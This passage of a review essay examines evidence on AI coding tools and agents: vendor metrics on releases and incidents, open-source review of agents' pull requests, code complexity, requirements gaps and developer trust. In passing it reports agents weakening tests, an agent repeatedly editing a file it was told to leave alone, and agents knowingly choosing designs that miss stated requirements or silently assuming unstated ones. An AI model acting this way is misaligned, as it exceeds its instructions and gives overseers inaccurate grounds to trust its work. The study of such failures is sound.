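Without AI, DORA's sample company makes 50 releases a year and 5% of them fail. Each failure takes four hours to repair and costs $100,000 an hour, so failures cost $1 million a year. With AI, the company makes 56 releases and 6% fail, which raises the annual cost to $1.344 million. The extra $344,000 is much less than the $11 million of developers' time that DORA assumes AI will free up, and the company ends its first year with a return of 39%.

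InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) makes clear that the rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption. DORA's survey linked AI adoption to more instability, but it reported a standardised effect, which does not translate directly into a number of extra failures. DORA calls the calculations "a high-uncertainty estimate". They help show which assumptions matter, but they are not evidence of how often AI-assisted releases fail.

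Faros reran the calculator with some assumptions taken from its own data. It tripled the change failure rate from 5% to 15%, as a stand-in for its figure for incidents per pull request, and the return fell to 15%. With Faros's other incident figure, a 36% rise, the failure rate would be 6.8% and the return about 37%, almost the same as DORA's. So whether failures make much difference to the business case depends largely on which of the two figures is used.

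The length of the dip affects the return even more. When Faros extended the dip from three months to twelve, the return fell to −36%. Neither company has measured how long the dip lasts, and Faros concedes that nobody yet knows whether it ends without further investment. In Faros's data, quality worsened over two years without recovering, which is consistent with either a long J-curve or a lasting decline.

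### More builds, but few more on the main branch

CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows, or runs of those automated steps, from 1 to 28 September 2025. The company's press release (CircleCI, 2026) puts the number of customer organisations at over 22,000. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, while the median team's rose by 4%.

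Throughput here means workflow runs per day, not changes completed. An agent that makes five attempts at a fix can start five workflows, so the measure partly counts failed attempts. The average also depends heavily on a few very active teams. If nine teams stay at 10 workflows a day and a tenth goes from 100 to 212, the average rises by 59% and the median doesn't change. CircleCI's most active team ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly ten times as many as the previous year's leader.

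The more useful figures separate feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, from the main branch, the shared version that teams normally release from.

| Position among CircleCI's teams | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that only the main-branch figures should count as throughput, because work on a feature branch hasn't been delivered. On that view, a typical team started more work and finished slightly less. But a team that merges fewer, larger changes will have fewer main-branch runs even if it finishes just as much work. The percentiles also rank each year's teams separately, so the last row does not mean that any particular group of teams grew by 26%.

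Main-branch workflows succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in more than five years. DEVOPSdigest's *Git Shipping Faster* gives 82.15% for the previous edition. CircleCI takes the decline as a sign that code quality is starting to suffer. But a workflow can fail without an outage, often because a test caught a fault before release. One broken test can also fail every later run until someone repairs it, so the rate depends on how quickly teams fix the main branch as well as how often they break it.

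The median time from a failed build to a successful one rose by 13% to 72 minutes across all branches, but fell slightly to 59.2 minutes on the main branch. Teams seem to have prioritized repairs that block releases, and most of the delay affected unfinished work.

CircleCI attributes the extra activity largely to AI, but its figures compare one year with the next rather than teams with and without AI. The success rate has also partly recovered, to 76.7% in a July 2026 update to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*, with main-branch activity level with a year earlier. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that the AI-written share of code at more than 500 companies using its measurement platform rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026. If AI-written code were steadily lowering the success rate, the rate should have fallen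 further with that increase. The two vendors have different customers, but the recovery suggests that some teams were adapting.

The update also claims that the most active 5% of teams went from running eight times as many main-branch workflows as the median team to nine times as many. But its starting figures, 13.4 and 1.7 runs a day, are the ones the annual report gave for all branches, so the update may be comparing earlier runs on all branches with later runs on the main branch alone.

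### Agents' changes that wait for review

LinearB, which sells software that measures developers' productivity, studied 2.7 million pull requests from 83,000 developers at 253 organisations for its 2026 benchmarks. According to the Finnish technology publication ETN, pull requests made by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as others. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of those written by people. Weaker organisations merged 37% of agents' pull requests.

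ETN's explanation is that an agent's pull request may have no clear owner. A developer who needs a change merged will remind a colleague to review it, but perhaps nobody does that for an agent. LinearB has a commercial interest in this explanation because its new product tells agents who owns the code and which changes are risky.

A long wait slows delivery but does no harm in production, and it suggests that the organisation has not started merging agents' work unread. A low merge rate is hard to interpret. If a developer asks three agents to attempt the same fix and merges the best attempt, two-thirds of the pull requests will go unmerged, as intended. If LinearB ranked organisations partly by merge rate, some gap between the best and the rest was inevitable.

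Agents may still open only a small share of pull requests. In Faros's data, pull requests that agents opened without a person starting the process made up less than 1% of the total, although people used AI to write many of the others. LinearB's figures are therefore better evidence of what could happen as agents' share grows than of why reviews already take longer.

LinearB also found that developers who used AI on at least 75% of their coding days merged 96% more pull requests a week than a year earlier, while those who didn't use it merged 3.6% fewer. As ETN notes, this doesn't prove that AI caused the whole difference. Developers with the most code to write may also use AI the most. The much smaller gain of 16% that Faros reported covers whole teams, including people who rarely use AI.

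### Low bases and self-selected customers

The practical effect of the 441.5% rise in Faros's median review time depends on how long reviews took before. The rise adds about 4.4 hours if the median was one hour, and about 4.4 days if it was one day. A team could absorb the first delay fairly easily, but the second would change how it works.

Faros reports that the number of lines deleted for every line added rose by 861%, to 9.6 times its earlier level. The earlier level must have been low for this to make sense, because teams that used to delete more than about 10 lines for every 100 they added would now be deleting more code than they add. Faros suggests that developers may be replacing poor AI-written code or clearing out old systems, but says it cannot tell which from its data. If Faros averaged teams' percentage changes, a few teams that once deleted almost nothing could also account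 for much of the rise.

Averaging percentage changes in rare events such as incidents can produce a rise from chance alone. Suppose every team averages three incidents per half-year, both before and after adopting AI, and the actual number varies at random. A team that goes from one incident to three shows a rise of 200%, while a team that goes from three to one shows a fall of only 67%. Teams that start with none drop out because their percentage change is undefined. The remaining teams will show an average rise of about 30%, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. That is about as large as the increases in incidents per pull request that look more plausible, but too small to explain a rise of 243%.

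The companies in these datasets also chose to buy the vendors' products. DX acknowledges that its sample leans towards organisations that have invested in measuring developers' productivity. Such companies may have better engineering practices than most, or they may have bought the product because they were already having problems. They may also record incidents that other companies miss. It is therefore unclear which way the sample is biased, and adding more customers of the same kind would not remove the bias.

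Even so, the vendors' data cover failures that could not be detected from the company records in the previous section. Faros and Cortex both report more incidents, which is some reason not to treat the slight fall in He and colleagues' revert share as proof that reliability was unchanged. The evidence for a moderate rise in total incidents is stronger than the evidence for a tripling of the risk per change, but neither company has shown how much of the rise AI caused. Their figures would be much easier to judge if they published the number of companies, pull requests and incidents behind each percentage, and the same counts for teams that adopted AI late.

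## Review of AI-written changes in open-source projects

Outsiders cannot check the vendors' figures, because the records behind them belong to customers. In open-source projects, anyone may propose a change by opening a pull request, and the maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to merge it. The code and most of the discussion about it are public, so researchers can see who commented on or approved a pull request, though not how carefully anyone read it.

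### Fewer changes merged unseen

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sampled 3,000 GitHub repositories that had received pull requests from both people and coding agents. They retrieved all pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 of them, more than 2.5 million in total. In mid-2025, these projects merged over 50% of agents' pull requests with no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for pull requests written by people held steady at 14%. By contrast, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes at the company that set out to double its output.

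A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges. In the typical project, the share of changes merged without review was near zero every month, for agents and people alike. Projects that did skip review seem to have chosen which changes to skip. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For people's changes, the unreviewed share stayed between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Merging an agent's test changes without review is risky because the agent may have weakened the tests.

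The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. The median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. That fits with more people looking at agents' work before merging it, but half of agents' pull requests still received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's.

### Whether the agent's user counts as a reviewer

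A pull request counts as reviewed even if the only person who looked at it was the developer who asked the agent for it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues therefore also recorded who took part:

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who wrote it or invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
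| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The shares of pull requests with no review are higher here than in the monthly figures because this table gives every project equal weight and covers the whole period. If one project reviews all of its 990 pull requests and another reviews none of its 10, the average of the two projects' unreviewed shares is 50%, although only 1% of all the pull requests went unreviewed.

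The same records give different rates of independent review depending on whether the agent or the person who prompted it counts as the author. Suppose Ana asks an agent to write the partial refund, reads the result and approves it. If the agent is the author, Ana is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent review (40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8), compared with 48.0% of people's (18.7 + 29.3). If the agent is only Ana's tool, she has reviewed her own work, and the agents' share drops to 25.4% (4.6 + 20.8), about half the human rate.

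The more useful count depends on the problem. Ana did not write the code, so she may well notice that it can send a refund twice. But if she misread the requirement and asked for a €20 refund, she will expect to see €20 when she checks. If nobody else looks at the change, at most one person understands it. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to misread requirements and comprehension debt, while the higher one is defensible for coding errors, provided developers read their agents' work closely.

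Among agents' pull requests that got some human review, the share reviewed only by the agent's user fell much less than the share of all agents' pull requests that got no human review. Most of the improvement since mid-2025 therefore seems to come from people reviewing more of the changes, often ones they requested themselves, and much less from a second person reviewing them too.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

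Agarwal, Miller and colleagues present the return of human review as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' finding that repeat reviewers came to approve more and comment less. Both findings can be true, because the studies measure different things and Yu and colleagues' data run from January to July 2025, before most of the fall in unreviewed merges. A project can review more changes while leaving fewer comments on each, for example by going from reviewing 50 of every 100 changes, with an average of one comment per review, to reviewing 88, with an average of 0.8.

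The rise in approvals of agents' pull requests does not seem to come from reviewers becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests about 7 percentage points less often than people's. By June, they approved agents' about 10 points more often, because approvals of people's work had fallen. Agents' changes had not become smaller, so size does not seem to explain the rise either.

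Improvement in the agents is harder to rule out. Yu and colleagues fitted a model to each reviewer's record and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience and the date rise together for each reviewer, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model can barely separate their effects. The rise in approval was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision, it was 3.8 points, with an interval that included zero. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern, but it uses the same dataset and its regression figures match those of Yu and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

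*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a reviewer on the Python project instructor who twice had to tell Devin, an AI coding agent, to leave a file alone. After months of agent use, the same reviewer merged, with little discussion, another Devin change that had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. Devin may have improved, the later change may have been easier, or the reviewer may have been paying less attention.

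### Why studies of the same agents disagree

Some studies find that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and others find the reverse for certain agents. Findings also differ on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. Many of the studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, so the differences must come partly from how researchers select and count pull requests.

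Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used AIDev to study popular Python repositories. They report the raw share of each agent's pull requests that projects merged. They also use a statistical model to estimate the chance of a merge in a typical repository, so that a few very active projects don't dominate the estimate.

| Agent | Pull requests | Raw share merged | Estimate for a typical repository |
|---|---|---|---|
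| OpenAI Codex | 5,954 | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 191 | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,218 | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 521 | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests. The raw merge rate was higher than that for Codex and lower for Claude Code. In the statistical model, the estimated rate for Codex is well below 85%, and Claude Code's is higher than Codex's, though the difference between the two agents is not statistically significant. The two agents probably change order because some repositories merge a very large number of Codex changes. The 85% is a raw rate, so it is only roughly comparable with the model's estimates.

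Whether merged AI-written changes are larger than human-written ones depends on the mix of agents studied. Claude Code's changes had more lines than people's, Copilot's had fewer, and the five agents together showed no significant difference. If one agent supplies most of the pull requests in a study, the results will mostly reflect that agent.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also looked for bugs that surfaced after merging. They searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their descriptions, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible. This is some evidence against a large rise in defects, but only weak evidence that agents write equally sound code, because agents did a lot of documentation, testing and routine updating,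 which is less likely to introduce bugs.

Keyword searches are also unreliable for identifying why code was later changed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, had people label the reasons for 618 later changes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, keyword rules scored 0.38 against the human labels, while language models scored about 0.7.

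Rahman and colleagues mainly studied how long merged code lasts before a person or agent modifies it, using 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. In 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code lasted for a significantly shorter time than human code. But lines in the same repository can change together, and a single commit that rewrites 5,000 lines is closer to one event than to 5,000. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed the difference, no more than chance would produce.

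For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the estimates almost always suggested that their code lasts longer than human-written code. A team may leave code alone because it works, but also because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### Faster for a while, more complex for longer

Reviewers are also supposed to keep code simple enough for the next person to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how that simplicity changed after open-source projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It used difference-in-differences to compare 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 matched projects that had not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, and separated those that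 already showed traces of an AI code editor from those that didn't.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

*Not statistically significant.

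Static analysis software flags suspicious patterns in code without running it. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is to follow. Both can indicate problems, but static analysis raises false alarms, and neither study counted failures that occurred when the software was in use.

With Cursor, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, after which the gain disappeared, but the increases in warnings and complexity remained. Most of the extra warnings came with the growth of the codebase, so a project that grew as fast without Cursor might have had about as many. Complexity, however, was about 9% higher than in projects with similar growth. The size of the total rise in complexity is less certain than it appears from the table, since the figure in the paper's discussion section is 25%.

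He, Miller and colleagues also found that more complex code slowed later work. But complexity would have to rise roughly threefold to cancel the initial boost from Cursor, so they think some developers became frustrated and stopped using it. A Cursor configuration file shows only that somebody tried the tool, not whether they kept using it.

These results transfer poorly to companies with established review. Half of the Cursor projects had at most three contributors, and at least a quarter had at most one, so often there was no second person to review changes. In the agent study, projects that had already used an AI editor had unusually complex code two months before they adopted agents, so some of the rise in complexity may predate the agents. Neither study measured review, so neither can show that closer review would have kept the code simpler.

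### When maintainers close the door

A stranger using an AI agent can produce a plausible contribution in minutes, but a volunteer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. A company can tell its developers to check their work before submitting it. An open-source maintainer can do little to make strangers do the same, except refuse their contributions or make contributing less rewarding.

In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, shut down their bug bounty programme, which paid people for reporting security faults. They did so to stop "AI slop", according to an article in The Register that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues cite. Ending the programme removes a reason to send in careless AI-written reports, but also the reward for finding a real fault. The change affects reports and does not by itself stop anyone from proposing AI-written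 code.

Restrictions on agent-written code would also affect the repository statistics. All 3,000 sampled projects had received at least one pull request from an agent, so the sample excludes projects that had kept agents out altogether. The finding that human review returned to its usual level therefore applies to projects open to agents' work, and may leave out the maintainers who found that work hardest to deal with.

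### A causal theory of review

Because their records supported opposite conclusions, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied what practitioners believe is happening. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, discarded those that were not about code review, and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document, with a quotation for each label. It processed each passage three times, once neutrally, once to find ways AI might weaken review and once to find ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

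Their central claim is that a team determines an agent's effect on its software during review. AI can make the software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. For example, requiring people to approve every change, rather than only the risky ones, can lengthen the wait for approval.

The polished look of AI-written code, with its tidy names and confident comments, can make reviewers read less closely and miss more faults. A reviewer might quickly approve refund code that can pay a customer twice. A reviewer who has seen an agent give different answers to the same request is more likely to distrust the polish, read every line and find the fault, though the review will take longer. The same code can therefore lead to different results in different teams.

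When reviewers skim, they do not learn how the code works, and this comprehension debt makes them worse at judging the next change. Suppose a reviewer skims the partial-refund code and never learns that refunds on an order must not exceed the payment. A month later an agent submits code for refunds in instalments, and the reviewer cannot see that it breaks this limit. Careful reading prepares the reviewer for later changes. A team can encourage it by requiring a close review of anything that moves money and making a named person answerable for it.

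Such a theory helps researchers decide what to measure. It separates how closely someone reads, how many faults they find and how long they take, which a count of comments or approvals does not distinguish. It also helps them avoid a statistical mistake. If reviewers miss more faults in polished code because they read it less closely, comparing only reviews in which people read equally closely removes that effect.

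The researchers describe their theory as proposed and did not test it, so it cannot show whether any of the links exists or how strong it is. Thousands of people may repeat a claim because they have seen it happen or because they have read the same posts. Companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles, and language models may have written others. The researchers also had to decide how to turn 4,838 labels into 26 factors, and another team might have chosen different factors.

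The theory may also be hard to disprove. If AI can improve or damage software depending on the team, almost any outcome will fit unless researchers measure expertise and review rules beforehand. An experiment could test whether polish makes reviewers read less closely and miss more faults by randomly assigning them a tidy or an untidy version of the same change, with the same planted fault. If they read both versions equally closely and find the fault equally often, that part of the theory is probably wrong.

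## Surveys and interviews on requirements, checking and trust

Company records and code repositories rarely show what a developer was asked to build, which questions nobody raised, or whether anyone could explain the code afterwards, so researchers mostly have to ask people. The answers are good evidence of what people believe, fair evidence of what they do, and weak evidence of what AI causes. In METR's first trial, for example, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

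### How an unwritten rule becomes a fault

Written requirements were often incomplete before AI. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) recounts how agile methods, which spread with the web in the late 1990s, cut requirements down to user stories (short statements of what a user wants) and relied on developers' expertise for the rest. That works if the developer notices a gap and either can fill it or asks someone who can.

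For *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners at 14 companies about how they turned requirements into AI-written code. Several had tried giving a model the requirement as documented and thrown the result away. Instead they broke each requirement down by hand into small programming tasks and added information the model lacked, such as the company's infrastructure rules or data format. One said this happens subconsciously and is hard to describe. None of them documented their prompts, although some went back to old chats to reuse them. A decision recorded only in a prompt could therefore be hard for a colleague to find.

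Breaking down a requirement is also when a developer is most likely to notice that something is missing. The interviews took place between November 2024 and February 2025, and most participants used chat assistants or code completion. Three participants suggested that AI could also break down requirements, which coding agents now do. An agent can therefore turn a vague request into finished code without anyone having thought through the cases the code must handle.

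Suppose the online shop is replacing its returns page, and a developer gives an agent the rule "refund customers who return an order within 30 days". The rule doesn't mention partial refunds, and the agent writes code that checks whether a return has arrived for the order and then refunds the full amount the customer paid. A customer who paid €90 for shoes and socks, after a voucher, sends back only the socks. She gets €90 instead of the €18 due for the socks.

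The later checks would probably miss this. The agent's tests cover whole orders, because the rule does, and they pass. A reviewer who compares the code with the written rule would find that they match. Even the alert for refunds that exceed the payment would not trigger, because the refund equals the €90 she paid. Customers who receive too much money seldom complain. Two hundred such returns a month would cost the shop €14,400 (200 × €72).

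An agent does not have to handle the gap this way. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents differ in their behaviour on everyday tasks, lists five ways an agent can respond when information is missing:

| Response | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks how much to refund for part of an order, and writes no refund code until someone answers |
| Proceeds and asks | Writes the refund code and asks the same question |
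| Proceeds and flags the assumption | Writes the code and notes that it assumes customers return whole orders |
| Proceeds without flagging it | Writes the same code with no note |
| Leaves that part out | Builds a page that cannot handle partial returns, and doesn't mention it |

A reviewer can challenge an assumption that has been flagged, but otherwise has to think of issues such as partial returns unprompted. For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners who write specifications for agents. One described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Another practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Claudino and colleagues add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell whether an assumption came from the developer or the agent.

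An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to choose its questions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests searching for cases where plausible readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour. The returned socks are such a case because the refund could be €90, €18 or nothing, depending on the reading. The agent would not need to ask if every plausible reading gave the same refund.

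### How much it helps to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much missing requirements affect whether AI agents build software correctly. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and may question a simulated client, another AI model that has the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help, and passes only if the result meets every acceptance test. For two models, Li and colleagues also ran the tasks in two other ways, one with no questions allowed and the other with the full requirements supplied at the start.

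| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% of tasks passed | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The full requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking. Each task has about five requirements, and an agent can meet most of them and still deliver software that does not meet the client's needs. If the chances of meeting each requirement were independent, a 92% chance for each would produce about the same pass rate (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66).

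The 5% and 6% figures overstate the harm that vague requests do in ordinary work. Some of the missing details were about how to start the program and how to format its inputs and outputs. An agent could hardly guess these, but a developer would notice and correct the errors within minutes, whereas a wrong refund rule is harder to spot. In another respect the benchmark is easier than real work, because the simulated client always knew the answer and another AI model checked each reply for accuracy. The manager of a real shop may never have thought about how vouchers apply to partial returns. Some of the researchers work for Upwork, which has an interest in how well agents do freelance jobs, though it is not obvious which result would suit it better.

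Even after the client had fully disclosed a requirement missing from the request, agents described it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, they explained the requirement correctly but then wrote code that failed its tests. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a related failure, in which an agent considers a design that meets a stated requirement but chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. For example, an agent told to spread a voucher over all items might find that old orders lack the data for this and use listed prices instead, which a clearer requirement would not have prevented.

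Some evidence from real projects links better specifications to fewer bug fixes. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications used to guide agents in 114 open-source repositories. In the third with the highest scores, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the lowest third. But the highest third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the lowest, so the difference may come from having more people to catch mistakes. Results for the density of bugs and security faults in the code were mixed. Claudino and colleagues present the association as a hypothesis to test, which seems right.

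### Comprehension, cognitive and intent debt

An agent can meet every requirement and still leave a team with code that its developers cannot safely change. This is usually called comprehension debt, but the term covers two problems that need different fixes. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of how its system works. Intent debt is the lack of a record of what the system is for, what constraints it must meet and why the team built it as it did. Both differ from technical debt, which is the extra work that messy code causes later.

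Suppose the shop discovers that it has been refunding too much, and an agent corrects the code to spread vouchers over all the items in an order. If nobody on the team knows which part of the code calculates each item's share, or what else would change if they altered it, the team has cognitive debt. If they understand the code but never recorded why they chose €18 for the socks over the listed €20, they have intent debt. A year later, someone may try to simplify the code by refunding listed prices, and customers who return everything in two parcels will get back more than they paid.

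Team members can reduce cognitive debt by reading the code, running it and explaining it to each other, but reading the code will not recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Storey argues that teams should record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later can be difficult or impossible. She thinks agents make this more urgent, since an agent that changes the refund code next year will have only the written record.

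Other writers distinguish these kinds of debt differently. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, found that practitioners tend to use comprehension debt for one developer's gap in understanding and cognitive debt for the team's. The difference matters because one developer's gap does little harm if a colleague can fill it. The problem is serious, according to Storey (2026) in *Cognitive Tours*, when no one can confidently explain the system or predict what a change will do.

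How much a team uses AI is a poor measure of any of these debts. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate a lot and keep the debt low by testing and explaining the results, while a single obscure but critical component can create a lot of debt. A survey that measures only how often people use AI therefore cannot detect the debt.

Most of the evidence that AI adds to these debts comes from students and small experiments. Storey describes a student team whose project stalled in its eighth week, when simple changes were breaking unrelated features and nobody could explain the team's design decisions. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) draws on students' diaries. One student wrote of struggling with even the "simplest syntax" when changing AI-written code. Professionals would not have that difficulty,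 though they also find large systems hard to understand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment with at most 35 people, who wrote code faster with AI but were then slower at tasks that required understanding it, such as finding bugs. That agrees with the lower quiz scores Shen and Tamkin found, but both studies are small.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources by practitioners, mostly articles and blog posts. Some describe the effect on repair, including one that contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. The review deliberately gives no figures for how common such experiences are, and its sources are not independent. Sixteen appeared in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review, had spread the term. The 76 sources are good evidence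 of what practitioners worry about, but they cannot show whether teams now understand less of their code than they did when developers copied it from websites and relied on libraries they had never read.

### Pressure to use AI, and no time to learn it

In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that was strongly promoting AI. The developers were 27 pairs of teammates, matched by role, seniority and main programming language. One member of each pair used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over two months in 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days, and the others on a median of 5.5.

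Many of the developers said managers now expected more from them because they had AI. Deadlines tightened, which left no time to learn the tools, so developers went back to the methods they knew and the expected gains did not come. Miller and colleagues call this the Productivity Pressure Paradox. One developer described it as "a chicken or egg problem", because getting better at writing prompts would take productive time. The company provided training, but one developer was overwhelmed by having more than ten AI learning meetings on the calendar in some weeks. Developers tended to find a colleague's demonstration on their own team's work more useful than general courses.

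Pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because one developer in every pair used Copilot often and had the same manager as the other. Some frequent users had set aside a day to learn it, or kept trying after early failures where their teammates gave up. The interviews also concern managers' expectations, not formal orders to use AI. Miller and colleagues say their study does not support causal claims.

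They studied developers learning to use Copilot, but not whether developers learned to check its output. The same shortage of time could plausibly affect checking. A team with no free afternoon to practise writing prompts is unlikely to find several weeks to rebuild its tests or rewrite its review rules. If so, a deadline that already assumes AI's gains takes away the time the team needs to adapt and prolongs practice lag.

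Engineers at Google describe similar pressure on reviewers. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, reports on 1,110 written survey answers from the third quarter of 2025. Respondents often used the time they saved writing code to check it or refine their instructions to the AI. Complaints about checking came up for all ten uses of AI that the researchers identified, from testing to writing documentation. An author could also save time while adding to a colleague's work, by quickly producing a large change that the colleague still had to review line by line. The answers don't measure how much time was shifted from one person to another in this way. The question was open-ended, and earlier questions in the survey may have led people to write about code generation.

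According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI's output. Time spent checking may have reduced the savings. But developers who have used AI for two years may also have forgotten how long the work took without it, and would then report smaller savings even if the actual savings had not changed.

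### Saying that you distrust code, and checking it

In a survey of about 1,100 developers by the code-checking company Sonar, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. If 52% don't always check the code and only 4% fully trust it, at least 48% sometimes commit unchecked code that they don't fully trust.

This may be less careless than it looks, because the two questions set very different standards. Few experienced developers would say they fully trust anyone's code, including their own, and even slight doubt puts a developer among the 96%. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) puts the share with little or no trust in AI's code at only 30%. Both figures could be true of the same developers if most of them trust AI's code somewhat.

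"Always" is a strict standard too. A developer who reads every line of the refund code but skips a script she will delete tomorrow does not always check, but she loses nothing by skipping the script. Someone may also commit code first and check it before opening the pull request. Sonar's figures would be a better measure of risk if they separated code that handles money or personal data from code that hardly matters.

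The 48% may also overstate careful checking. People tend to over-report habits they think they should have, and "checking" could mean anything from working through each case to seeing that the program starts. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on only about 21% of pull requests by April 2026. That figure covers review by colleagues, so it doesn't contradict what developers said about checking their own commits, but it shows that a team can have a checking step and still check very little.

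Of the surveys discussed here, *The Agentic Pivot* comes closest to measuring whether checking has kept up with AI adoption. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking engineering work, surveyed more than 1,100 engineers and engineering leaders for it. Among the leaders, 74% said AI was speeding up code generation, and 78% said their teams still relied on the same traditional peer review. If the same leaders answered both questions, at least 52% reported both (74 + 78 − 100).

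The figure shows that many teams have not redesigned review, but an unchanged process may still be adequate. A team whose reviewers had time to spare may need no new rules, and keeping human review may be wiser than dropping it. Reviewers can also read less while the process stays the same on paper. Whether teams needed to redesign review depends on how many more changes each reviewer now faces and how many faults get through, and leaders did not report either.

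### Confidence, and the grounds for it

Perforce, which sells version control and other development software, found that 77% of respondents were confident in AI's outputs, while 39% had full automated audit trails, which record what the AI did. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% were confident without a full automated trail.

Whether that confidence is justified depends on what the AI does. If it suggests code that people then test and review, the team can judge the code itself and may have little need for a log of how the AI produced it. But if an agent changes records in a live database without a log, nobody can be sure which records it changed or which to restore. Even a full audit trail doesn't show that the AI acts correctly, because it records mistakes, such as excessive refunds, along with correct actions.

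Confidence in AI's output measures how willing people are to rely on it, which is one part of operational trust. Whether they have good grounds to rely on it depends on whether the system's owners can say what it should do, notice when it does something else, stop it and restore what it changed. An audit trail helps with noticing and restoring, but it doesn't help the shop with partial refunds if nobody ever decided what they should be.

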